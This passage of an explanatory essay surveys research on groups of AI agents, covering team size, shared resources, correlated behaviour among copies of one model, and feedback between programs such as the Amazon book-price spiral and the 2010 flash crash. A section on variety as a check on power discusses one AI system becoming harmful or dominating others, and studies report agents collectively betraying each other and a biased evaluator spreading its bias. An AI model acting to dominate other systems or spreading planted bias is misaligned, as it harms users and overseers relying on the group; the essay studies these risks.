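Agents in larger teams were also less likely to act. Between teams of four and teams of sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol. The number of active agents went from about 2.6 to 1.6 for Sonnet 5, and from about 3.3 to 4 for GPT-5.6-sol. This is nearly the opposite of the unilateralist's curse, since some agent had to cut jobs and hardly any did. Paliskara and colleagues think this pattern fits a team in which no agent takes responsibility for deciding what matters most.

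However, the scenarios differed between team sizes, so the jobs and budgets changed along with the number of agents, which alone may not explain the drop. The larger teams' low scores were also more closely linked to spending on work that was never finished than to participation.

The gap was smaller in the merge queue, where four users wanted their code in a release that had no room for all of it. Opus 5 teams merged 81 per cent of the best possible value, against 92 per cent for the coordinator. The coordinator almost always merged the more valuable changes first, which the teams rarely did. In the group orders and bookings, one user had a special request, such as paying more so that others could pay less, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but it reached that agent's working context before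 the order was placed in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases.

Letting agents message each other didn't always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams without messaging booked urgent patients in time, and found new slots for the people they displaced, in 81.0 per cent of cases. Teams with messaging did so in 69.5 per cent. GPT-5.6-terra, one of the other models, did slightly better with messaging. The clinic's agents shared a calendar and patient notes, so they could see what others had done even without messages. This was harder to see in the budget environment.

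A coordinator reads every request in one place, so part of the gap may come from differences in information rather than divided loyalties. The clinic results suggest that information isn't the whole explanation. Among the cases where facts about a patient came in over several calls and an Opus 5 team missed the deadline, the agent handling the case had all the relevant facts 57 per cent of the time.

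### Eighty agents building one game

The agents in Paliskara's teams had different users. Anthropic tested the effect of group size when all the agents work on the same project. It gave each group of 10 to 80 Claude agents twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Every agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. To change the shared code, an agent had to open a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone then merges or rejects.

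With older models, the share of pull requests that the agents merged fell steeply as the groups grew. In the groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, and most of these requests were still open at the end. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of what they opened, but mainly because their agents rarely worked on the same files, which reduced the overlap between plans in the formula. Only Sonnet 5 merged at a high rate while its agents shared a fairly large amount of code. This shows that agents in a larger group don't have to interfere with each other, and that the newer models avoided this in two different ways.

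Neither measure reflects the quality of the work. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and a speed no human could play at. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference. Agents can avoid collisions by staying in their own files, but someone still has to combine the parts into one game.

Other studies also find that adding agents raises total output but lowers efficiency. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled its groups from 10 to 20 agents without giving them more time. Most models completed more tasks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency at turning requests into finished tasks fell from 99.8 to 73.2 per cent, and o3-mini's from 95.4 to 46.8 per cent. In software projects, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent became more efficient as the group grew, until the extra work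 of coordination brought diminishing returns.

### When more agents do better

Some of the strongest recent results come from groups of agents. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents at once for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. This shows that a very large group can do useful work, but not whether working as a group helped the agents.

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* by comparing agents that shared notes with the same number working alone. The agents played ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 puzzle games without instructions. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it does very poorly on these games, leaving room for improvement. Teams of three solved 4.6 per cent of games, about as many as the best of 13 separate agents would have. Teams of five solved 8.0 per cent, matching the best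 of 33. Most of the gain came from a few games. All 64 agents that tried one of these games alone failed, but teams of five solved it 65 per cent of the time.

A team can pass on progress, and Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a small model. Let Xᵢⱼ be the time agent *i* needs for step *j* of a task. Separate agents finish when the quickest of them has done every step itself, while a team needs only the quickest agent at each step:

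T(separate) = minᵢ Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ

T(team) = Σⱼ minᵢ Xᵢⱼ

Suppose one agent would take one hour on the first step and five on the second, and another would take four hours and two. Each would need six hours alone, but together they need three, because the slower agent at each step can copy the faster one's result.

Communication helps only if the agents can recognise progress. In the puzzle games, they can see when they have cleared a level. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they often can't tell a good partial solution from a bad one. Pairs that talked succeeded there 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 62.4 per cent for independent pairs. Talking also uses resources at the start. On two games where communication had helped, Park and colleagues gave five agents a fifth of the normal budget each, and the team did worse than one agent with a full budget.

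Adding agents to a team doesn't keep improving its results. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, divided 100 agents in different ways on tasks that a program could score. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent on all four tasks where they compared the two. Increasing a single team from 64 to 100 agents lowered its score on all four. They ran each large team only one to five times, and the drop may partly reflect the forum where agents posted, which showed the biggest teams only new and unread posts. Agents also copied each other's best solution, which pulled large teams towards a single approach.

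The benefit of separate teams comes from being able to keep the best of several attempts. If scores have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the best of N attempts averages about

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

for large N. On one task, agents working alone averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. An exact version of the formula puts the best of 100 single agents at about 82 and the best of ten teams at about 92. (The measured gap was somewhat larger.) One team of 100 is a single attempt, however good its average.

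In Anthropic's 45-agent vulnerability search, Mythos Preview agents that shared a forum found 266 security flaws in 15 open-source projects, while independent agents found 21. But the forum group used about four times as many tokens, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the core directories that Anthropic had told the independent agents to search. Within those directories, the two methods used a comparable number of tokens per flaw. They had only 12 flaws in common, so the group was useful mainly because it looked in different places.

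The cost of adding agents can cancel out the gain. In Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), two models built 50 web applications. Each model worked both as a single agent and as a lead agent with up to five helpers at a time. The table gives the share of tests that the applications passed and the average cost per application.

| Model and reasoning effort | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
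| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6%, $1.22 | 84.9%, $3.07 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0%, $4.82 | 90.4%, $8.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5%, $4.08 | 91.2%, $9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8%, $23.77 | 93.2%, $122 |

Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as one agent, and the difference in score is statistically significant only in the first row. For Sol, one agent set to higher effort scored higher than the medium-effort team, though it cost more and took three times as long. Vals AI ran each set-up only once, but its results suggest that a team adds little when one agent can nearly do the job alone.

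### What separates the two kinds of task

Adding agents helps when one success is enough and failures can be discarded, but it does harm when one failure is enough. The formula behind the unilateralist's curse, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, applies in both cases. It gives the chance that at least one of N agents does something that each has an independent probability p of doing. If each of four agents has a 16 per cent chance of finding a security flaw, there is about an even chance that at least one will find it. If each has a 16 per cent chance of deleting something important, there is about an even chance of losing it.

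The tasks that benefited from more agents also kept the agents from damaging one another's work. Each of Wang's agents had its own sandbox, an isolated workspace, so a bad idea spoiled only that agent's copy. In the vulnerability search, an agent that missed a flaw didn't affect the others' findings. The users of the shared budget had no such separation, because every token one job used was unavailable to the others.

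How the risk changes also depends on whether new agents bring resources with them. Wang and Park generally gave each extra agent its own budget, so adding agents didn't leave less for each one. Park's teams lost their advantage when they had to split one agent's budget. Yuan's groups shared a fixed stock, so each added agent left less for the others. It would be misleading to compare these results as if they measured the same effect of adding agents.

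A common goal helps but isn't enough. The older models in the game experiment were all working toward the same game and still left hundreds of changes unmerged, because they had no easy way to tell whose version was better. A score that everyone can check settles that question without a manager, as in Park's puzzles. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a lead agent that handed out the work, the teams did worse than independent agents on the three tasks they tested, because the workers had to wait for the lead and could learn from each other only through it. More messages don't necessarily help either. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), helpers rarely wrote to one another, and teams that communicated more didn't score higher.

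When users want different things, there may be no score for deciding between them. Ruth could give ten agents a copy of the website each, let them try ten ways of making it faster, and keep the fastest version. If she ran the same ten agents on the live server, they would compete with Omar's report for the disk and with each other for the processors, and a speed test would not measure how much his report was worth.

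## Are different kinds of agents safer together than copies of one kind?

Ruth's, Omar's and Piet's agents could all have been copies of one language model. Their plans collided because their users wanted different things. Ten agents with the same task can also differ, because each can run on a different model with its own habits about when to start a job and which service to try first.

People who recommend diversity among AI agents may mean different goals or different ways of pursuing the same goal, and the two have nearly opposite effects. Different goals make it more likely that one agent's success rules out another's, while varied approaches to the same goal spread agents out, so fewer of them want the same thing at the same moment.

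### Scoring a group with different goals

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, adapted a measure of public controversy to mixed groups of people and AI agents. They score a group on one "problem area" at a time. The score is the probability that two members picked at random hold incompatible goals in that area. When every goal rules out every other, this is

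score = pairs with different goals ÷ all pairs

If ten agents are split evenly over whether the shop's server should run overnight, 25 of the 45 pairs disagree and the score is 0.56. If nine want it on and one wants it off, only nine pairs disagree and the score is 0.20. A third option, such as running it only at weekends, can raise the score further. A split of four, three and three gives 33 disagreeing pairs and a score of 0.73. Agents with no view don't conflict with anyone, so four against four with two indifferent scores 0.36. For *k* goals, the score is highest when the agents are split evenly among them, and it approaches (k − 1)/k as the group grows.

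The full model allows for partial conflict and for how much each agent cares about an area. Each pair of agents adds c√(w₁w₂) to the score, where *c* is the probability that their goals are incompatible, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights, from 0 to 1, that they put on the area. Kierans and colleagues apply this to a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommendation software. The three score 0.09 on groceries, where the software's suggestions save the customer time, and 0.42 on household goods, where the software encourages late-night purchases that the customer regrets and returns. Simply calling the software "aligned" or "misaligned" would hide that difference. The numbers only illustrate the method, since the researchers chose the conflict values themselves.

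The model is less useful for scarcity, because it treats two agents with the same goal as fully compatible. Ten agents that each want as much processor time as possible would score zero but still overload the server. Ruth's and Omar's goals are compatible only if the disk is large enough, so someone has to work out whether the goals conflict before choosing *c*.

### Why sameness makes demand swing

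As at the El Farol bar, a service can overload even when average demand is exactly right. How much demand varies from round to round depends on whether the agents tend to change their minds together. If each of *n* agents requests a place with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two agents' decisions is ρ, then, as Mori and Johnson's *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* sets out, the variance of total demand is

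np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation, a measure of the typical swing, is the square root of this variance. It grows in proportion to √*n* when the agents are independent (ρ = 0) and to *n* when they always make the same choice (ρ = 1). The table shows the swing when each agent makes a request 60 per cent of the time.

| Correlation between agents | Typical swing, 100 agents | Typical swing, 400 agents |
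|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| 0.1 | 16.2 | 62.7 |
| 1 | 49 | 196 |

With 100 independent agents, a service with 70 places would cover the average demand of 60 plus two typical swings. With a correlation of only 0.1 between agents, it would need about 92 places. Independence also becomes more valuable as the group grows. Quadrupling the number of independent agents only doubles the typical swing, so each agent needs less spare capacity. If the agents all move together, the swing quadruples too, and the spare capacity needed per agent stays the same.

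*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models how much money each agent needs in reserve to cover its losses with 99 per cent confidence. A single agent needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, each needs $153, but in a fleet that shares one base model, each needs $782.

Copies of one agent can act independently. If a hundred copies of a program each flip their own coin every round, their choices are as independent as those of a hundred different programs. Copies act alike when they reason from the same information to the same conclusion. Agents can also be safer together than independent ones if one tends to hold back when another goes ahead, as colleagues do when they take turns.

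### How alike are copies of one model?

Language model agents seem to act alike a good deal of the time. Anthropic describes its agents as "low variance", meaning that they often do the same thing where people would do many different things. The 18 agents out of 30 that picked the same branch name had all started at the same time. In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to create something impressive, more than half the agents built either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

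Agents that all make the same bad decision can do harm, even though choosing the same story title is harmless. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. The agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models. That seems right for three office agents with different users and files. It is less reassuring when many agents read the same outage notice, because the shared situation removes much of the variety that came from their backgrounds.

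Whether using copies of one model hurts also depends on whether the agents need to make matching or different choices. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play one-round games with copies of themselves, without communicating. Each copy knew that the others ran on the same model. Scores ran from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for a standard benchmark of uncoordinated play.

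Copies generally did well when the game rewarded choosing the same action. When it rewarded choosing different actions, several small open models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result. But GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in these games, so copies of a stronger model can sometimes choose different actions. The researchers tested larger teams only with the open models, and most of those did worse than the benchmark once there were three actions.

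Yuan and colleagues call this difficulty the "symmetry trap". In one of their tests, copies of a model had to choose targets in a shared scene at the same moment, without exchanging messages. The agents predicted a teammate's choice with more than 90 per cent accuracy when they needed to choose the same target, but only about 30 per cent when they needed to divide the targets. An agent that switches targets to avoid its copy may fail because the copy reasons the same way and switches too. Randomness can lead them to different targets, but it also makes them worse at choosing the same one when the task requires it.

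### Are models from different companies different enough?

Agents from different companies may still behave alike, so buying from several companies may not avoid these problems.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each response explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared the remainders. These were more strongly correlated between more capable models, but having the same maker did not significantly predict correlation. The researchers calculate that averaging over any number of such models would still leave about half of one model's variance.

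The exact strength of that finding is uncertain. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they aren't independent observations. The researchers also averaged five answers per scenario before comparing models, which removes some of the random variation that would make individual agents differ in a real market.

Studies of forecasting have found similar results. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents on the same model had a correlation of about 0.68. A group of *n* forecasters whose errors have correlation ρ is equivalent to roughly n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten of these agents were equivalent to about 1.4. Their joint accuracy was 67.6 per cent, no better than a single agent's 70.2 per cent.

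*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Even excellent forecasters' errors would be somewhat correlated, because when an event they all sensibly rated unlikely happens, they are all wrong in the same direction. The figures therefore overstate how far the models share a flaw, but a user who consults all three will still often get the same error from each.

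Discussion can also make a varied group of agents more alike. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had agents with different roles review code, job applications and scientific papers over several rounds. In all three tasks, the agents' scores moved closer together, drifted towards the ends of the scale and changed less from round to round. In the hiring task, the researchers instructed one evaluator to favour stereotypical candidates. Its bias spread to the other evaluators and remained after the researchers removed the biased one.

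Mixing models from different families did not noticeably reduce these problems. Reviewers who learn from each other should converge, so convergence isn't bad in itself. In the coding task, the reviewers lowered the overall rate of security flaws, but certain flaws became more common because all the agents overlooked them.

Agreement can be useful when the shared information is right. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which language models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The price followed the asset's true value more closely as the number of language models grew. The researchers then showed every agent eight comments claiming that the signal of the asset's fair value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level with random traders alone. Each market used copies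 of just one model, so this doesn't show whether a mixture would have resisted the false comments. A mixture would also have mispriced the asset if all its models had believed them.

### Seven small models and one resource

The physicist Neil Johnson tried to separate the effects of variety, learning and group formation in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to try for a resource that could serve between one and six of them. The agents used six language models from three families, GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, with GPT-2 appearing twice. The models had between 124 and 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is tiny by present standards.

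The models didn't reason about the resource. Each received a string of digits showing how many agents had tried in recent rounds, and predicted the next digit. Outside code then added up the probabilities the model gave to every number within capacity. Call the result *f*, the forecast chance that demand will fit. Each agent also had a disposition *p* between 0 and 1, and it tried for the resource with probability

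pf + (1 − p)(1 − f)

If the forecast is 0.8, an agent with p = 1 follows it and tries 80 per cent of the time. An agent with p = 0 does the opposite and tries 20 per cent of the time, while one with p = 0.5 tries half the time whatever the forecast. An agent gains a point if it tries when demand fits within capacity or holds back when it doesn't, and loses a point otherwise.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication. He calculated the results for levels 1 and 2 and ran the other three 20 times each, with different random seeds and 500 rounds per run.

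| Level | Agents | Overload when places were scarce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent coin flips with probability C/N | Lowest |
| 2 | Identical models that adjust their dispositions | Highest |
| 3 | Different models with fixed dispositions | Between levels 1 and 5 |
| 4 | Different models that adjust their dispositions | Higher than level 5 |
| 5 | As level 4, but agents also form groups | Lower than level 4 |

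The ranking changed at a capacity-to-population ratio (C/N) of about 0.5. The coin flips caused the least overload below that ratio, and levels 4 and 5 had almost no overload above about 0.6. Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents. He concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging points should give every car the same cheap software, but that with five charging points it should invest in different models that learn.

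The groups at level 5 help explain the change. The seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own. If the members of each group act as one, the variance of demand is proportional to the sum of the squared group sizes, which is 3² + 3² + 1² = 19. If all seven acted as one, it would be 7² = 49. Splitting the agents into smaller groups therefore limits the largest surges in demand, which is why groups reduced overload when places were scarce.

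When places were plentiful, forming groups was slightly harmful because demand still varied more than it did without groups. With 15 agents, forming groups lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at a ratio of 0.40 and raised it by 8.9 points at 0.67.

The crossover is easier to see in a simplified case where the two groups of three always do the opposite of each other and the remaining agent can choose either way. Demand is then always three or four, so two places are never enough and four always are.

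### Did variety cause the overload?

Johnson's abstract lists model diversity among the things that increase overload when resources are scarce. The comparison behind that claim isn't a fair test of diversity, because level 1 differs from the other levels in more than having identical agents. Level 1 agents flip coins with probability C/N, so their average demand equals capacity by design. Agents at the other levels never learn the capacity. The outside code uses it to calculate *f*, but nothing sets those agents' average demand to match it.

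The table gives the exact chance of overload for seven agents that flip coins, first with a probability matched to capacity and then, for comparison, with a probability of one half regardless of capacity.

| Places for seven agents | C/N | Overload, probability C/N | Overload, probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 36% | 23% |
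| 5 | 0.71 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 0.86 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coins reproduce the main pattern without any variety, learning or groups. They do much worse than the matched coins when places are scarce, start to do better near a ratio of 0.5, and almost never overload the resource when places are plentiful. With one place, Johnson's level 5 agents overloaded it in 91.5 per cent of rounds, close to the fair coins' 94 per cent.

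This happens because average demand stays near half the group. Johnson spaced the starting dispositions evenly from 0 to 1, so if all the forecasts agreed, average demand would begin at 3.5 whatever the capacity. He reports that in level 5 it stayed around three or four even when more places were available. So when places were plentiful, much of the success came from leaving some empty, which a measure of overload doesn't count as a loss.

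Among the agents that learned, groups of different models did better under scarcity than groups of identical ones. Identical learners did worst of all, because all seven could move together. The study has no group of identical language models with fixed dispositions to compare with level 3, so it can't isolate the effect of variety without learning. The advice to give the electric cars identical software makes sense only if that software chooses at random and somebody gives it the number of cars and charging points.

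The groups were also not entirely spontaneous. Outside code let agents build up loyalty to a group and move to one with similar dispositions. Of the seven starting dispositions, three were above one half, three were below and one was exactly in the middle, so the agents started close to a split into three, three and one. Johnson says that the crossover still appeared with random starting dispositions, and he leaves open whether agents on real devices would form groups on their own.

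He also reports that some individuals benefit while the system fails. When only one place was available, agents that followed their forecasts won up to 84.2 per cent of the time. But staying away from an overloaded resource also counted as a win. The agents got nothing in most of their wins, because the resource was overloaded in 91.5 per cent of rounds.

Larger models also did badly, so small size alone doesn't explain the poor results. Mori and Johnson tested larger models in groups of three or four and told them both the group size and the capacity, which removes the main objection to comparing them with matched coins. With four agents and two places, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 53.8 per cent for smaller models from the same companies and the 31.25 per cent expected from coin flips.

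Part of this gap comes from the scoring. The researchers told the agents to earn as many points as possible, under the same rules as in Johnson's game. If all four agents independently make a request 65 per cent of the time, none can earn more by changing its own rate, and the resource overloads in 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models were therefore about as safe as independent selfish players would have been. The larger models did worse. However, the two sets of runs also differed in the personalities assigned in the prompts and the amount of randomness added, so model size may not be the cause.

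The personality prompts had a bigger effect than model size. In groups of three with one place, cautious agents caused overload in 25 per cent of rounds, agents that expected trends to continue did so in 81 per cent, and optimists in 89 per cent. The optimists caused overload because they made requests nearly all the time, not because they surged together, as their decisions were almost uncorrelated. Three independent agents that each make a request 80 per cent of the time would overload a single place in 90 per cent of rounds. Copies can therefore overload a resource by sharing a habit of asking too often, even when their timing is independent, and adding randomness to their timing won't fix that.

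### Variety as a check on power

Another argument for variety comes from the fear that a single system could dominate. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) propose "agentic neurodivergence", which means deliberately giving agents different principles to act on. One agent might aim for the best outcomes, another follow rules, and others seek truth or novelty. According to King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), the intended result is that if one system becomes harmful, others can counterbalance it.

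Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues argue that it is wiser to manage disagreement among many AI systems than to try to perfect one. They start from Kurt Gödel's proof that any sufficiently rich formal system contains truths it can't prove, and Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. They infer that sufficiently general AI will always be partly unpredictable, and that nobody can therefore guarantee its alignment. This doesn't follow, because Turing's result rules out only a method that works for every possible program, and engineers may still be able to predict or restrict a particular one. But the case for using many systems doesn't depend on this inference, since even if alignment is merely difficult, there is reason to want a safeguard against one system's failure.

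*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) makes an earlier version of the argument. It calls for agents with "orthogonal or partially overlapping goals" and claims that the chance of all the agents becoming harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. If each of five independent agents has a 10 per cent chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all five do is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

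The calculation depends on the agents becoming harmful independently, which the forecasting studies call into question. If there is a 2 per cent chance that a shared flaw makes all five harmful together, the joint risk is at least 2 per cent, about 2,000 times higher than for independent agents. Different goals don't remove that risk if the agents share training data or believe the same false report. Even if the five are independent, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one becomes harmful. That is less serious than all five becoming harmful only if the others can stop it in time.

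The experiment doesn't test this. The researchers ran ten ethical debates in two settings and analysed 1,029 comments. In one setting, a human provocateur challenged commercial models. In the other, two open models with subversive instructions challenged other open models. The open models changed their opinions more often and covered a wider range of ideas than the commercial ones, but both the models and the provocateurs differed between settings, so it is hard to tell which caused the difference. No agent had power over anything, so none could dominate or need to be stopped.

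The researchers think openness to influence makes a group of agents more resilient, and King's College London adds that the commercial models' firmness would make them harder to correct if they had already gone wrong. But in these debates, most of the influence came from the agents with subversive instructions. If other agents can easily persuade an agent to drop a harmful view, they can probably also persuade it to adopt one.

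Even if the proposal works, it addresses a different problem from the overload studies, which measure how often agents exceed a shared capacity. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues ask whether one agent can get its way over all the others. A group with many different goals could often exceed shared capacity and still prevent any one agent from dominating, just as a government with separate branches can be slow and quarrelsome but hard for one person to seize. Anthropic's three backend agents had different goals and enough power to block each other. In the episodes that never settled, no agent dominated, but the users still had no stable version of the backend after four hours.

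## What changes when ordinary software acts by itself and people act through AI?

Besides the three agents, the online shop's server runs a backup program, a spam filter and a tool that orders packaging. Until recently, these other programs ran only when someone pressed a button. Ordinary programs and devices that now decide and act without an instruction are called smart software.

If Piet lets the backup program choose when to run, the program becomes an actor, and the server has to accommodate one more plan. If the shop has an agent answer emails in place of a clerk, the number of actors stays the same, but one of them now works much faster and all night. If Ruth instead keeps her job and does most of it through an AI assistant, the number of actors also stays the same, but she can change far more files in a day.

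| Change | Number of actors | Speed | Reach | Similarity of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool becomes an actor | Rises | Rises, since nobody has to start it | Whatever the tool could already touch | High among copies of one program |
| A machine replaces a person | Stays the same at first | Rises most | About the same job | Rises if one product replaces many people |
| A person acts through AI | Stays the same, with more plans each | Rises | Rises most | Rises if many people consult one model |

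More actors mean more pairs that can conflict. Faster actors can do more damage, mainly because people don't notice problems any sooner. If two programs undo each other's work *r* times an hour and a person takes *T* hours to notice, the programs do it *rT* times before anyone steps in. A program that makes a thousand changes an hour can therefore do a hundred times as much damage as a clerk who makes ten, unless someone notices a hundred times sooner.

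In 2012, a technician at the trading firm Knight Capital forgot to copy a piece of code to a server, so the system kept repeating orders that it had already filled. The firm lost $460 million in 45 minutes (Chiodo and Müller, 2025, *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*). Hammond and colleagues expect systems that act alone to have a competitive advantage over those that keep a person in the loop, which gives firms a reason to accept such risks.

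When ordinary software begins to act by itself, many new agents can appear at once. Chiodo and Müller imagine several electricity companies whose programs each switch on customers' car chargers and appliances when demand is lowest. If every program starts charging at 2 a.m., a million chargers drawing 7 kilowatts each would add 7 gigawatts of demand, about the output of seven large nuclear reactors. British suppliers already handle surges when viewers boil kettles after a popular television programme, but they can predict those from the broadcast schedule. The charger surge is hypothetical, and random start times would prevent most of it.

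### A $23 million book about flies

Programs can also affect each other through feedback, when each one's output is the other's input. This can happen between simple programs, and even between people. Chiodo and Müller describe a dinner party where the host thought it rude to leave a guest's plate empty and the guest thought it rude to leave food on a plate. The host kept serving and the guest kept eating until someone else at the table explained.

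In spring 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but two sellers were offering new copies, the cheaper one for $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the page for the next week and described what he found in a blog post, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), which the AI Incident Database reproduces.

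Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

or an increase of about 27 per cent. The recorded prices fit this well. On the first day, bordeebook's copy must have cost about $2.198 million, and ten rounds of growth bring that to $23.7 million, which is where the price peaked on 18 April. (Chiodo and Müller give the first multiplier as 0.9963, but that would have produced a peak of only $23.2 million.)

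Both rules made some sense. Eisen supposes that profnath owned a copy and wanted to slightly undercut the other sellers. He suspects that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if a customer placed an order, so it needed a markup. Each program followed its rule every day, until nobody would buy the book from either seller.

If one program multiplies the other's price by *a* and the second multiplies the first's by *b*, then *t* rounds multiply both prices by (ab)ᵗ. Prices climb without limit if *ab* is greater than 1 and fall towards zero if it is less. Under profnath's rule, any markup above about 0.17 per cent would have started a climb, which could have gone unnoticed for a long time. At 27 per cent a round, a price of $135 takes 51 rounds, or about seven weeks, to reach the peak.

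On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23. The other seller's price soon fell to $134.97, still 1.27059 times profnath's, so probably only one seller had intervened. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the spiral earlier.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Feedback between trading programs contributed to a much more serious event, in which the main US share indices fell by about 9 per cent and recovered almost completely within 36 minutes. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission investigated the event and published their findings in *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

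On a day when investors were already nervous, a mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it held. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 share index. The company gave a program a nearly unconstrained plan, which was to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

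This rule was flawed because volume doesn't measure how many people want to buy. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another. According to the staff report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second stretch while adding only about 200 to their holdings. All this trading counted as volume, so the rule made the fund's program sell faster.

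A simple model gives a sense of the effect. Suppose other business comes to V contracts a minute, and each contract the fund sells changes hands *m* times in total. If *m* is below about 11, the fund's sales settle at

0.09V ÷ (1 − 0.09m)

contracts a minute. With V at 10,000, that is about 990 if each buyer keeps the contract, and about 1,640 if fast traders pass it on four more times. If each contract changes hands twelve times, sales never settle, because every contract the fund sells creates enough volume to make it sell more than one contract in the next minute. This is the same condition as in the book example, where the price climbed because a full round multiplied it by more than 1.

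Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the program sold about 35,000 contracts. By then, buyers' standing orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its earlier level. Meanwhile, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40.

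The market crashed even though the fast traders' programs worked as usual. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. They found that the high-frequency traders' buying and selling followed price changes in the same way during the crash as it had earlier in the week. All the short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts overall, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000.

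The exact cause remains in dispute. Chiodo and Müller partly blame a small trader who had placed large orders he meant to cancel, which misled other people's programs about demand. The data firm Nanex argued that the fund never submitted orders that would execute immediately, but the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half its orders would. How much the fund contributed is therefore uncertain, but both the official account and the later one about cancelled orders involve programs reacting to other programs' orders.

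### Did Wikipedia's bots really fight?

Wikipedia's bots are small programs that do chores such as repairing links and removing vandalism. They all work for the same encyclopedia, so they should be among the programs least likely to interfere with each other. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) examined ten years of edits in 13 languages and counted reverts, which are edits that undo another editor's work by restoring an earlier version of a page.

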